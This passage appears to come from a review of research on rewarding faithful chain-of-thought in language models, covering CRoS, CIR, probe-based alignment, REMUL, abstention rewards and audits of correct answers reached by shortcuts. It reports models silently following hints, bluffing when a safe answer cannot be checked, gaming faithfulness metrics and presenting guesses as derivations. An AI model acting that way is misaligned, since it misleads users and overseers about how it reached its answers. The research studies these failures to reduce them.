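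They also sampled many responses to the same hinted question. With the professor hint, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The model can therefore acknowledge the hint, but someone who reads only one response may not see it do so. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or in a visual pattern, sampling more responses barely raised the chance of an acknowledgment.

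### Scrambling the steps

Xiao Yu and colleagues, a different team from the one that devised CIR, argue that cutting a trace or inserting mistakes is a poor way to measure dependence. Both change what information the trace contains, so a model can raise its score by writing traces that suffer badly from the change. Their alternative, CRoS, keeps every step and shuffles the order. Its score is

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ),

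where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, s is the original trace and the s̃ⱼ are M shuffled versions of it. They used two shuffles per trace. If the answer becomes much less likely after shuffling, F is high.

The score affects the reward only for rollouts with the right answer. A program ranks those rollouts by F and gives them evenly spaced adjustments from −0.3 to +0.3. If three of eight rollouts are right, they get −0.3, 0 and +0.3 on top of the 1 for a correct answer. A right answer therefore always earns more than a wrong one with the same formatting.

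In this design, the probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning began. This weakens the link to causal faithfulness, because the reward measures whether the order of the steps affects the old model's probabilities, not whether the model in training uses those steps.

Xiao Yu and colleagues compared CRoS with other rewards in the Gemma-3-4B puzzle experiment described earlier. For hints, they counted only cases where the model changed a correct answer to the wrong answer in the hint. The validity figures below are CoT-Pass@1 divided by Pass@1, both of which are calculated from more attempts per problem than the accuracy figures.

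| Reward | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Right answers with a valid trace | Hint-driven answers that admit the hint | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.0% | 42.5% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Answer only | 41.8% | 42.5% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Answer and CIR | 34.2% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Answer and SR | 43.8% | 37.4% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Answer and inserted mistakes | 43.0% | 41.8% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
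| Answer and CRoS | 46.8% | 42.4% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

CRoS produced the most admissions, at 34.0%, followed by the untrained model at 20.2%. A stricter count, which required the trace to name the source of the hint or the supplied answer, gave 26.0% for CRoS, 13.3% for the answer-only reward and 12.1% for the untrained model. CRoS still leads on the stricter count, but the answer-only reward moves from slightly below the untrained model to slightly above it, so this experiment does not settle whether answer-only training makes traces less honest.

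The other columns are less encouraging. With CRoS, the model got more problems right, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace stayed at about 42%, so they were as likely to be lucky as before. In a 12-billion-parameter version, that share was somewhat higher under CRoS (51%) than under the answer-only reward (46%). CRoS's lead in accuracy also shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3 when the test used 500 problems of each kind instead of 100.

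The model trained with CRoS also followed hints more often. In one case it correctly calculated the chance of exactly two heads in six coin flips as 0.234375, noted that the metadata gave 0.24609375, and answered with the metadata's number. It disclosed hints more often, but it did not follow fewer of them silently. Multiplying the sycophancy rate by the share of hint-driven answers that did not admit the hint gives a rough rate of silent hint-following of about 14% with CRoS and 11% with the answer-only reward.

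The poor result for CIR seems to contradict the finding by Qinan Yu and colleagues that it doesn't reduce accuracy. Much of the difference comes from what the two teams tested. On new examples of the puzzles used in training, the model with the CIR reward was only 2 points behind the answer-only model (32.5% to 34.5%). It fell further behind on unfamiliar puzzles, but not in every test. When both models trained on a single kind of puzzle, the CIR model did better on unfamiliar ones (43.4% to 39.2%).

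The traces did get worse with the CIR reward. They averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the answer-only reward. Only 31% of their steps contained useful information, compared with 52%, and only 30% of the traces explicitly derived their answer.

### Comparing the trace with the model's internal state

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, examine the model's internal activations as well as its answers. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect from these activations which strategy the model is using. A second check determines which strategy the reasoning trace describes. Their score, CoT-interpretability alignment, measures how well the two strategies match. It averages two F1 scores, one for detecting that the model uses the expected strategy and one for detecting that it does not, so 1 is a perfect match.

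In long multiplication, for example, a model finds 39 × 44 by writing the partial products 156 and 1,560 and adding them to get 1,716. If someone replaces 156 with 160 and the model continues with 1,720, it is using its written work. If it still writes 1,716, it probably recalled the answer. The probe, trained on such cases, distinguishes the two without altering the work. In 24% of Qwen3-8B's traces, the written work added up correctly, but the probe indicated that the model had not used it. The larger Qwen3-14B was more accurate but depended on its written work less often. Changing a partial product altered its sum 46% of the time, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B.

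The researchers then rewarded alignment:

R = R_accuracy + 1 if the trace and the probe agree, and R = R_accuracy otherwise.

They tried several training methods. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer high-scoring responses to low-scoring ones. The other two tasks were questions that require combining two facts, such as who the mother of someone's spouse is, and multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. Accuracy for the hint task was measured on the same questions without the hints.

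| Task | Alignment before | Alignment after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact questions | 0.511 | 0.549 | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Questions with hints | 0.586 | 0.707 | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Multiplication | 0.590 | 0.678 | 76.3% | 84.7% |

Hong and colleagues also trained models with each part of the reward alone. Across three models and three tasks, rewarding accuracy alone left alignment near or below its starting level. Rewarding alignment alone raised alignment almost as much as the full reward did, but it made answers to the two-fact and hint questions less accurate. In multiplication, it also improved accuracy, because the model started using a reliable method. The full reward gave the highest alignment in all nine cases. GRPO with the full reward gave smaller gains than DPO in most cases and lowered alignment in one.

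The improvement had two causes. In multiplication, the models changed how they reasoned. Among the cases where alignment improved, tampering with a partial product changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% after. In the other two tasks, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training. There, the models reached their answers the same way as before but reported how they did so more accurately.

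This difference matters for lucky guesses because a model that learns to use written multiplication replaces recall with a method that works, while a model that learns to report a shortcut can keep using it. In one example, a Llama model had to choose the most typical problem preschoolers have with forward rolls, and the prompt suggested a wrong option. Before training, the model correctly reasoned that the answer was "losing the curl" and did not mention the suggestion. After training, it again identified losing the curl as the most characteristic problem, but mentioned the suggestion and chose the suggested option.

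### Answers that depend on bad reasoning

An answer can depend completely on a false trace. If the model miscalculates 4 × 39 as 146 and then adds 1,560, it gets 1,706, and correcting 146 to 156 would change the answer. Hong and colleagues found many such cases and used them to confirm that their probe detects use of the written steps and not just correctness. An openly stated guess can also pass a test of dependence, as in the earlier example of the model that could not make out the picture.

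Jia and Mu show that when an answer depends on the reasoning, mistakes in the reasoning can also spread to the answer. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. A measure based on inserted mistakes would give the hard problems the best score, because the model followed the mistakes most often there.

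The same measure penalises a model for catching its mistakes. If it notices the altered step and returns to the right answer, its answer appears not to depend on the trace. When Xiao Yu and colleagues based a reward on inserted mistakes, 12% of traces contained signs of self-correction, compared with 18% under the answer-only reward.

CIR has a different weakness, which is that its formula can give a higher score when the model commits to the answer later. In the train example, the model did the division in the third quarter of the trace and earned 0.21. If it fills the first three quarters with restatements of the question and divides only in the last, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.95, and CIR rises to 0.32, even though the calculation is the same. A reward for CIR could therefore teach a model to delay. This danger remains theoretical, because the traces in the CRoS experiment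 became short and vague instead of long and padded. However, delaying the useful step and leaving it out both exploit the same dependence on early cuts.

Finally, a model may not need written reasoning to answer an easy question. In school arithmetic, Gemma-2-9B almost always reached the right answer despite the altered step, usually without mentioning the change. That is a reason to distrust the trace as an explanation, but not to think the answer was a guess. GRPO reduces the problem because an easy question lowers the dependence score of every rollout in the group. But when all the answers are right, the remaining differences in that score determine which rollouts training reinforces, and a model that can already answer without the trace can increase its reward only by becoming more dependent on it.

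## The case that explanation rewards cost accuracy

If a reward stops a model from guessing, the model loses the points it earned from lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 26% of those correct answers are lucky. Lucky guesses then account for 60 × 0.26 = 15.6 percentage points of its accuracy, and sound derivations account for the other 44.4. If training removes the lucky answers and changes nothing else, accuracy falls to about 44%, even though the model can solve as many questions as before.

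To stay at 60% accuracy, the model has to make up all 15.6 points with sound derivations. Its unsound attempts, right and wrong together, are 55.6% of all attempts, so training has to turn 28% of them (15.6/55.6) into sound right answers. That is plausible if the model was guessing at questions it could have worked out, but not if the questions are too hard for it.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, ran a similar experiment using instructions instead of a reward. They told three strong models not to rely on shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search, and to decline if they had no rigorous solution. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. A panel of judge models checked the answers for shortcuts, and the share of problems answered correctly without one fell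 from 34.7% to 31.3%. So of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 were shortcut answers and 3.4 were apparently sound. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts found in a test set, so some of the 3.4 points may have been shortcut answers too.

The results were better on competition mathematics, which is easier for these models. One version of the instructions raised the rate of correct answers with sound reasoning from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could replace some shortcuts with derivations when the problems were easy enough.

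### Listeners that finish the trace

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness and performance conflicted during training. Their method, REMUL, treats a reasoning trace as faithful if other models reach the same answer after reading only its beginning.

A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. A program cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each piece, along with the question, to three "listener" models. The listeners continue the reasoning to answers of their own, without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns a point for each match:

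r_match = Σ_listeners Σ_cuts 1[listener's answer = speaker's answer].

With three listeners and three cuts, the maximum is 9. The correct answer plays no part, so a speaker can earn full marks for a mistake that every listener also makes. The researchers therefore tried a balanced reward as well:

r_balanced = r_match + 3 × 1[speaker's answer is correct].

The formula as written gives up to 9 points for matching and only 3 for correctness, although they describe it as rewarding correctness and faithfulness equally. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reproduce scores 9, which is more than the 8 points (5 + 3) for a right answer that five of them reproduce.

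They trained two models of about 14 billion parameters on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other benchmarks. The table gives averages over the four. Hint admissions measure how often the model cites the hint as the reason when a hint changes its answer.

| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint admissions | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
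| Matching only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Balanced reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

The balanced reward left both models slightly worse on both measures than no training. Qwen3 improved on either score when trained on that score alone, but when it trained on both, the matching score rose more slowly and correctness stagnated.

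Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two signals conflict. The 9-to-3 imbalance might explain why correctness stalled, but a reward dominated by matching should still have raised hint admissions, as rewarding matching alone did. So the two terms probably did interfere with each other somewhat.

### Training the two aims separately

REMUL avoids the mixture by training in two stages. The first uses reinforcement learning to optimise matching alone. The second fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the correct answers and calculates the error only on the words of the final answer, so it doesn't directly train the trace.

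Both models ended up more accurate than before training and acknowledged hints more often. Qwen3 also needed more of its own trace before it could answer correctly, which is evidence against cheating by stating the answer in the opening lines for every listener to copy.

REMUL was still less accurate than training on correctness alone, by about 1 point for Qwen3 and 1.5 points for Phi-4. On the largest benchmark, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, Qwen3's gap was 2.6 points. The second stage also risks creating the kind of mismatch that tests of answer consistency are meant to detect. If a trace leads to the wrong answer, fine-tuning on the answer alone teaches the model to write the right one anyway.

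*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics was 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a solver rewarded only for correct answers and a translator that rewrote the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained for both aims scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of its low score.

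Their method also preserves accuracy by leaving the solver's guesses in place. When the solver guesses correctly, the translator is rewarded for writing a convincing proof of an answer the solver never derived. This makes the guess harder to detect for anyone who reads only the translation.

### A 14-point gain from dropping faithfulness

In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained small Llama models to analyse scientific arguments. In a task called claim detection, the model reads the numbered sentences of a grant abstract and lists the numbers of those that contain a testable claim, for example "0,2,5". The reward adds up scores for the answer, faithfulness, use of the source text and format. It multiplies the sum by a gate that lowers the reward if the reasoning is too short or overlaps too little with the source.

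To measure each term's effect, they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with one term missing at a time. Removing the faithfulness term raised the model's accuracy at claim detection from 84.75% to 99%. They kept the term, and suggest that a model without the consistency requirement may exploit weaknesses in the metrics instead of reasoning better.

Their explanation fits the results on a second task, in which the model decides whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Removing the faithfulness term raised accuracy from 71% to 99.5% but lowered the F1 score from 43.2 to 33.3. In the test set, 98% of the sentences are irrelevant, so a model can reach 98% accuracy by giving that label every time.

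The explanation is less convincing for claim detection, where F1 also rose, from 82.5 to 95.4. The faithfulness score may instead have been mostly noise. It came from natural language inference, which estimates whether one passage implies another, but a list of numbers such as "0,2,5" is not a statement that a passage can imply.

The short training is another possible cause. The runs that left out reward terms lasted only one and a half passes through the data. Elsewhere in the paper, the 1-billion-parameter model reaches 95.5% on claim detection after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, apparently with every term in place. The faithfulness term may have slowed the model's learning without limiting how well it could eventually perform.

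Some of the lost accuracy may also be due to chance. *Why2Speak* (2026), which tested a faithfulness reward on models that decide when to act, reports that three runs with the same accuracy reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did. The faithfulness term also improved accuracy in one of Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona's tasks. When the model had to classify evidence as supporting or refuting a claim, removing the term lowered accuracy from 68.75% to 62.5%.

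### Guess, admit the guess or abstain

A model that can't derive an answer can guess without saying so, guess and admit it, or decline to answer. On the train question with four options, a guess earns 0.25 on average under an answer-only reward, whether or not the model admits it, and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should always guess.

Adding a score for valid reasoning can penalize honesty. A judge will easily mark down an admitted guess but might pass a guess presented as a derivation. The admitted guess is much better for a user, because it gives the same answer with a warning. Similarly, Ren and colleagues let their models decline because a ban on shortcuts might otherwise encourage models to hide them.

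Giving credit for abstaining changes the calculation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule with an adjustable threshold τ:

- a correct answer earns 1 − τ
- a wrong answer earns −τ
- abstaining earns 0.

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − τ, so it should answer only if p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.5, a blind guess among four options loses 0.25 on average. The rule discourages such guesses, but the model still has to estimate p.

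A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the questions are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds that any fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered, so developers generally have to retrain the model or switch to another one if mistakes become more harmful.

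In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on factual questions using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column shows the results under the +1/0/−1 rule.

| Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
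| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

Credit for abstaining lowered accuracy by 21 points and the rate of wrong answers by 32 points. The model scores much worse on a benchmark that counts only right answers, but whether it is worse overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Some of the lost accuracy was avoidable. Early in training, many groups of rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earns more than the average reward in these groups, so the model can learn to abstain on everything before it learns to answer. Once every rollout abstains, the rewards are identical and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

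KARL, an alternative, rewards abstaining only when no rollout in the group is right. If any rollout is right, it penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. To avoid the trap, the first stage of training also uses the simple right-or-wrong reward on part of the data.

KARL's rule suits open factual questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds. On a four-option question, eight blind guesses include at least one right answer 90% of the time, so the rule would usually count the question as one the model can answer and penalise the model for abstaining.

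Abstention rewards are also limited more generally because they depend on the chance of being right, not on the reasoning. Most of these rules still favor answering when a model can recall an answer with 90% reliability but cannot derive it.

### When bluffing pays

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards for tasks in which one kind of answer is rewarded even though it can't be checked. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can test that. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" always gets a reward of b. A valid counterexample gets r.

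When the function is buggy, "correct" is a bluff that earns b every time. An attempt at a counterexample succeeds with probability p, so it earns pr on average. In a group of n rollouts, k of which bluff, the average advantages (without dividing by the standard deviation) are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

Training therefore favours bluffing if b is greater than pr. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so r had to be above 0.41 for training to favour attempts over bluffing. The table shows what happened at three values of r.

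| Payment for a valid counterexample | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.817 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 93% | 45% |

A reward just below the threshold eliminated the honest answers within 20 steps. The highest reward instead led the model to call more than half of the correct functions buggy.

Across seven sets of conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, no run with pr above b collapsed into the safe answer. A few runs with pr slightly below b also avoided collapse, because training raised the model's success rate before bluffing took over. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real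 checker did not.

On a logic task, they also fitted a linear probe to the model's activations before reinforcement learning. The probe could still largely separate the two kinds of problem after the model had begun giving the same answer to both. They call this behaviour bluffing because the model's activations still contained the information that its answers no longer reflected.

The same arithmetic applies to abstention, where "I don't know" is the safe answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70.1% of its attempted school mathematics problems right. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when λ is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. The model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems at penalties below that, and on at least 99% at four times that penalty, including all the problems it had previously solved in all eight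 attempts. Credit for abstaining mostly switched the model between answering nearly everything and answering almost nothing, rather than teaching it which problems it could solve.

Explanation terms can create a similar safe option because, as in the bridge question, a wrong answer can still earn points for its citations and reasoning. If a model can collect those points reliably, a difficult derivation is worth attempting only if its average reward is higher.

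### Where the conflict appears

Rewarding better explanations doesn't always make answers less accurate. The step reward that Pham and colleagues tested improved both faithfulness and answers at three model sizes, and rewards for locating evidence made answers more accurate in some work on code and photographs. Whether the two goals conflict seems to depend on the model, the task and the quality of the explanation score.

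Explanation rewards may be more likely to conflict with accuracy in small models, which have fewer sound derivations to replace their guesses with, but size is not enough to predict the conflict. The faithfulness term appeared to hurt a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but Pham and colleagues' largest gain in faithfulness came in their smallest model. REMUL's balanced reward failed in models of about 14 billion parameters.

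The evidence against noisy explanation scores is stronger. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced REMUL's three listeners with one chosen at random, Qwen3's accuracy on their hardest benchmark fell from 33.3% to 29.2%, below its level before training, and the gain in how often it admitted using hints disappeared. In *Why2Speak*, the faithfulness reward measured how much the model's behaviour changed when a program altered its reasoning trace. The model could raise that score by relying on having a block of reasoning, regardless of its content, and the reward improved neither faithfulness nor performance.

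Conflict is also likely when a model can earn the reward without reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images and are rewarded only if the answer is correct and the trace is consistent with it. Some training prompts included a correct caption or a correct piece of reasoning. Relying on this help was the easiest way to earn the full reward, so the models learned to do that instead of learning to tell good reasoning from bad. The paper concludes that such a reward needs a base model that can already tell them apart.

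The order of training can reduce the conflict. The search agent VERITAS was more accurate when its faithfulness term was added late, and KARL builds up knowledge before it encourages abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar effect on their harder logic task. They first trained a model by rewarding only valid proofs, then began rewarding bluffing too. The model gave the honest answer on at least 67% of the problems where bluffing was possible. Models rewarded for both from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered to at most 47%.

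## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

The calculation of what would be lost by banning guessing assumed that 26% of a model's correct answers were lucky. Extra reward terms would correct almost nothing if the real figure were 1%, but at 50%, half of the answers that training reinforces would come with bad reasoning. Published estimates range from nearly 0% to 100%, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as flawed.

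The most useful measure for training is the share of correct answers that have a flawed reasoning trace, because an answer-only reward reinforces only correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, 10 of them through flawed reasoning. Its lucky share is 10/40, or 25%. If 45 of its 60 wrong answers also have flawed traces, then 55% of all its answers have flawed traces, but 45 of those 55 answers receive no reward.

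The image model TreeVGR gave answers that contradicted its own reasoning trace in 26.0% of cases. This is a separate measure from the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning.

### Shortcuts on frontier science problems

Ren and colleagues, who found that instructions against shortcuts lowered accuracy on hard problems, also measured how often models take shortcuts without such instructions. They audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, which are newer than those in the other audits described below.

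The audit looked for solutions that replace an essential step with a shortcut and never establish the answer independently. It allowed unusual methods and numerical checks of results the model had already derived. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that this is 81% metal by mass, as the problem required, and stopped without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). A sound solution to a similar problem first derived an equation relating the masses, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

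Some of the shortcuts do not rely on luck, however. Another problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from that number's sixth root, then tested nearby numbers until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory they think the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. A reward that penalised this solution would discourage a valid method. Such cases are probably a minority, since most of the shortcuts involved guessing a formula or an answer.

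The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and two of the three had to agree that a solution was a shortcut. They saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. No model judged its own solutions, so when one of these three had written the solution, both of the others had to agree. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcuts among correct answers | Shortcuts among all answers |
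|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 60.4% |

GPT-4.1 took a shortcut in 60% of its solutions. Only 7% of those shortcuts led to the right answer, but they make up 44% of its correct answers because it got so few answers right. Gemini's share is the lowest at 8.2%, though the stricter voting rule for judges' own solutions probably lowered it.

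Ren and colleagues also report that shortcuts rise from 2.2% of solutions on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, which are more common on harder problems, so the share of correct answers that are lucky may not rise as steeply. Models got 89.1% of the textbook problems right, so even if every shortcut there led to a correct answer, only about 2.5% of the correct answers were lucky.

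The judging panel's accuracy is a bigger problem. The panel agreed with PhD specialists on 75.4% of a sample of solutions, missing 40 of the 103 shortcuts the specialists confirmed and wrongly flagging 32 of the 190 sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow, because false alarms outnumber missed shortcuts when shortcuts are rare. If 10% of a model's correct answers were shortcuts and the panel made errors at the same rates, it would flag 0.10 × 61% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 21% of them, which is the rate reported for GPT-5.5. At these error rates, the panel undercounts only when more than about 30% of the solutions are shortcuts.

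The specialists' sample contained unusually many suspicious solutions, so false alarms are probably less common elsewhere, as the 2.2% on textbook problems suggests. But the true lucky shares could be either lower or higher than the table shows.

Newer models do not always take fewer shortcuts. On the same set of problems, the share of all solutions with a shortcut fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

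### The right verdict on the wrong flaw

Lucky answers should be more common when a model only has to say whether a piece of code is vulnerable. Sun and Meng (2026) tested this in *DREA* on 100 Python functions with documented security flaws and their repaired versions. In their system, a strong model decides what to investigate and a small one fetches code from the rest of the project.

Their Lucky Hit Rate is

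correct "vulnerable" verdicts with a wrong explanation / all correct "vulnerable" verdicts.

GPT-4.1 judged each explanation against the public description of the flaw and the code that fixed it. An explanation had to identify the type of weakness, the relevant code, the cause and how an attacker could exploit it. A plausible account of a different flaw counted as wrong. In a sample of 50 cases, GPT-4.1 agreed with one security researcher 96% of the time and with another 94% of the time.

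| Model | Flaws detected, function only | Lucky Hit Rate, function only | Flaws detected, whole project | Lucky Hit Rate, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 41% | 80 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 | 46% | 59 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 26% | 53 | 32% |

Access to the whole project helped DeepSeek-V3.2 explain 36 flaws correctly instead of 23, but its Lucky Hit Rate also rose because it called far more functions vulnerable. With this access, it gave the right verdict for the wrong reason on 44 of the 100 flawed functions and called 45 of the 100 repaired functions vulnerable. Many of its lucky hits may be false alarms that happened to be on flawed functions.

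Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, found a similar problem with a different set of flaws. In one case, a call to strncpy reads past the end of a piece of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the code vulnerable but blamed a different call and described the use of strncpy as good practice, so a developer who trusted the report would repair the wrong line.

Ten models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, were tested on 114 flaws and their repairs. GPT-5 compared each model's account of the cause with a human-verified reference. The models gave the wrong cause for 34.6% of their correct verdicts. This rate fell to 26.1% when the prompt named the class of weakness to look for, and was 30.3% across both prompts combined. Size alone did not solve the problem, since Grok-4's rate was 30.5% when the prompt did not name the class.

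These percentages are not directly comparable with the Lucky Hit Rate because their denominator includes correct verdicts that repaired code is safe, where there is no flaw to explain. Among correct alarms alone, the rate can be much higher. Llama 3.1 8B called over 80% of the flawed functions vulnerable but found the right cause in fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct alarms had the wrong explanation. Without the extra help, the ten models' verdicts were right 1,172 times out of 2,280, or 51%, about the same as tossing a coin.

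Most mistakes were failures to understand the code or reason about it, such as ignoring an existing check that made an attack impossible. Invented variables and functions were less common. Sun and Meng noticed that models often gave "insufficient input validation" as the flaw, regardless of the actual flaw.

### Rare in mathematics, common in comparisons

The strongest evidence that lucky answers are rare comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, against reference solutions. The paper describes the rate of correct answers with invalid reasoning as "extremely low" for every model tested.

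In the other task, a model had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt and give its reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared those reasons with human-written ones. Among correct choices, the reasons were flawed 26.10% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for such comparisons. In one example, both responses listed causes of the French Revolution. The model called both accurate and preferred the one with the better structure. The human reviewer preferred the same response, but because the other contained historical errors.

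The paper attributes the contrast to the number of possible answers, which is plausible. If a model finds the real reason with probability p and otherwise guesses at random between two options, lucky guesses make up (1 − p)/(1 + p) of its correct answers. At p = 0.5 that is one third, close to the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a thousand equally likely answers instead of two, it would be 0.1%.

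But the two measurements also apply different standards, since a solution to a mathematics problem has to be valid, while a judgment about two responses has to resemble a human's. A model that gives a good reason the human reviewer did not mention can fail the second test. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's reasons with the reviewer's, and different versions of this comparison were right 80% to 94% of the time on 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.

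### Why open answers can still be lucky

How often flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer depends on more than the number of possible answers. Blind guesses at open answers to hard science problems almost never succeed, but models can narrow the possibilities and then test a candidate against the conditions in the problem, as with the thallium salt. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of all solutions on one physics benchmark and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even though both are difficult. They suggest that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to guess and check than formulas are, but they did not test this directly.

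A model can also reach a correct answer from memory. In one problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope, which differs from that of an ordinary hanging chain. It got stuck working out the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added two lines of justification.

Some questions seem to lead both strong and weak models to correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had solved at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever with flawed reasoning. They then tested leading 2025 models on these problems. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems because the researchers selected the set for flawed reasoning. They do suggest that a stronger model takes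 fewer shortcuts on the same questions but still takes some.

### How much the judge matters

The choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of task. When Ren and colleagues gave three models the same 300 solutions and instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%.

Judges that look for mistakes in individual steps can be too strict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examined 90 solutions with correct answers in which a 7-billion-parameter judge had reported an error. Only 44.4% of the flagged steps contained an error, and in 8.9% the solution later corrected it. The other flagged steps were correct reasoning, statements of a plan, or text that the software had split in the wrong place.

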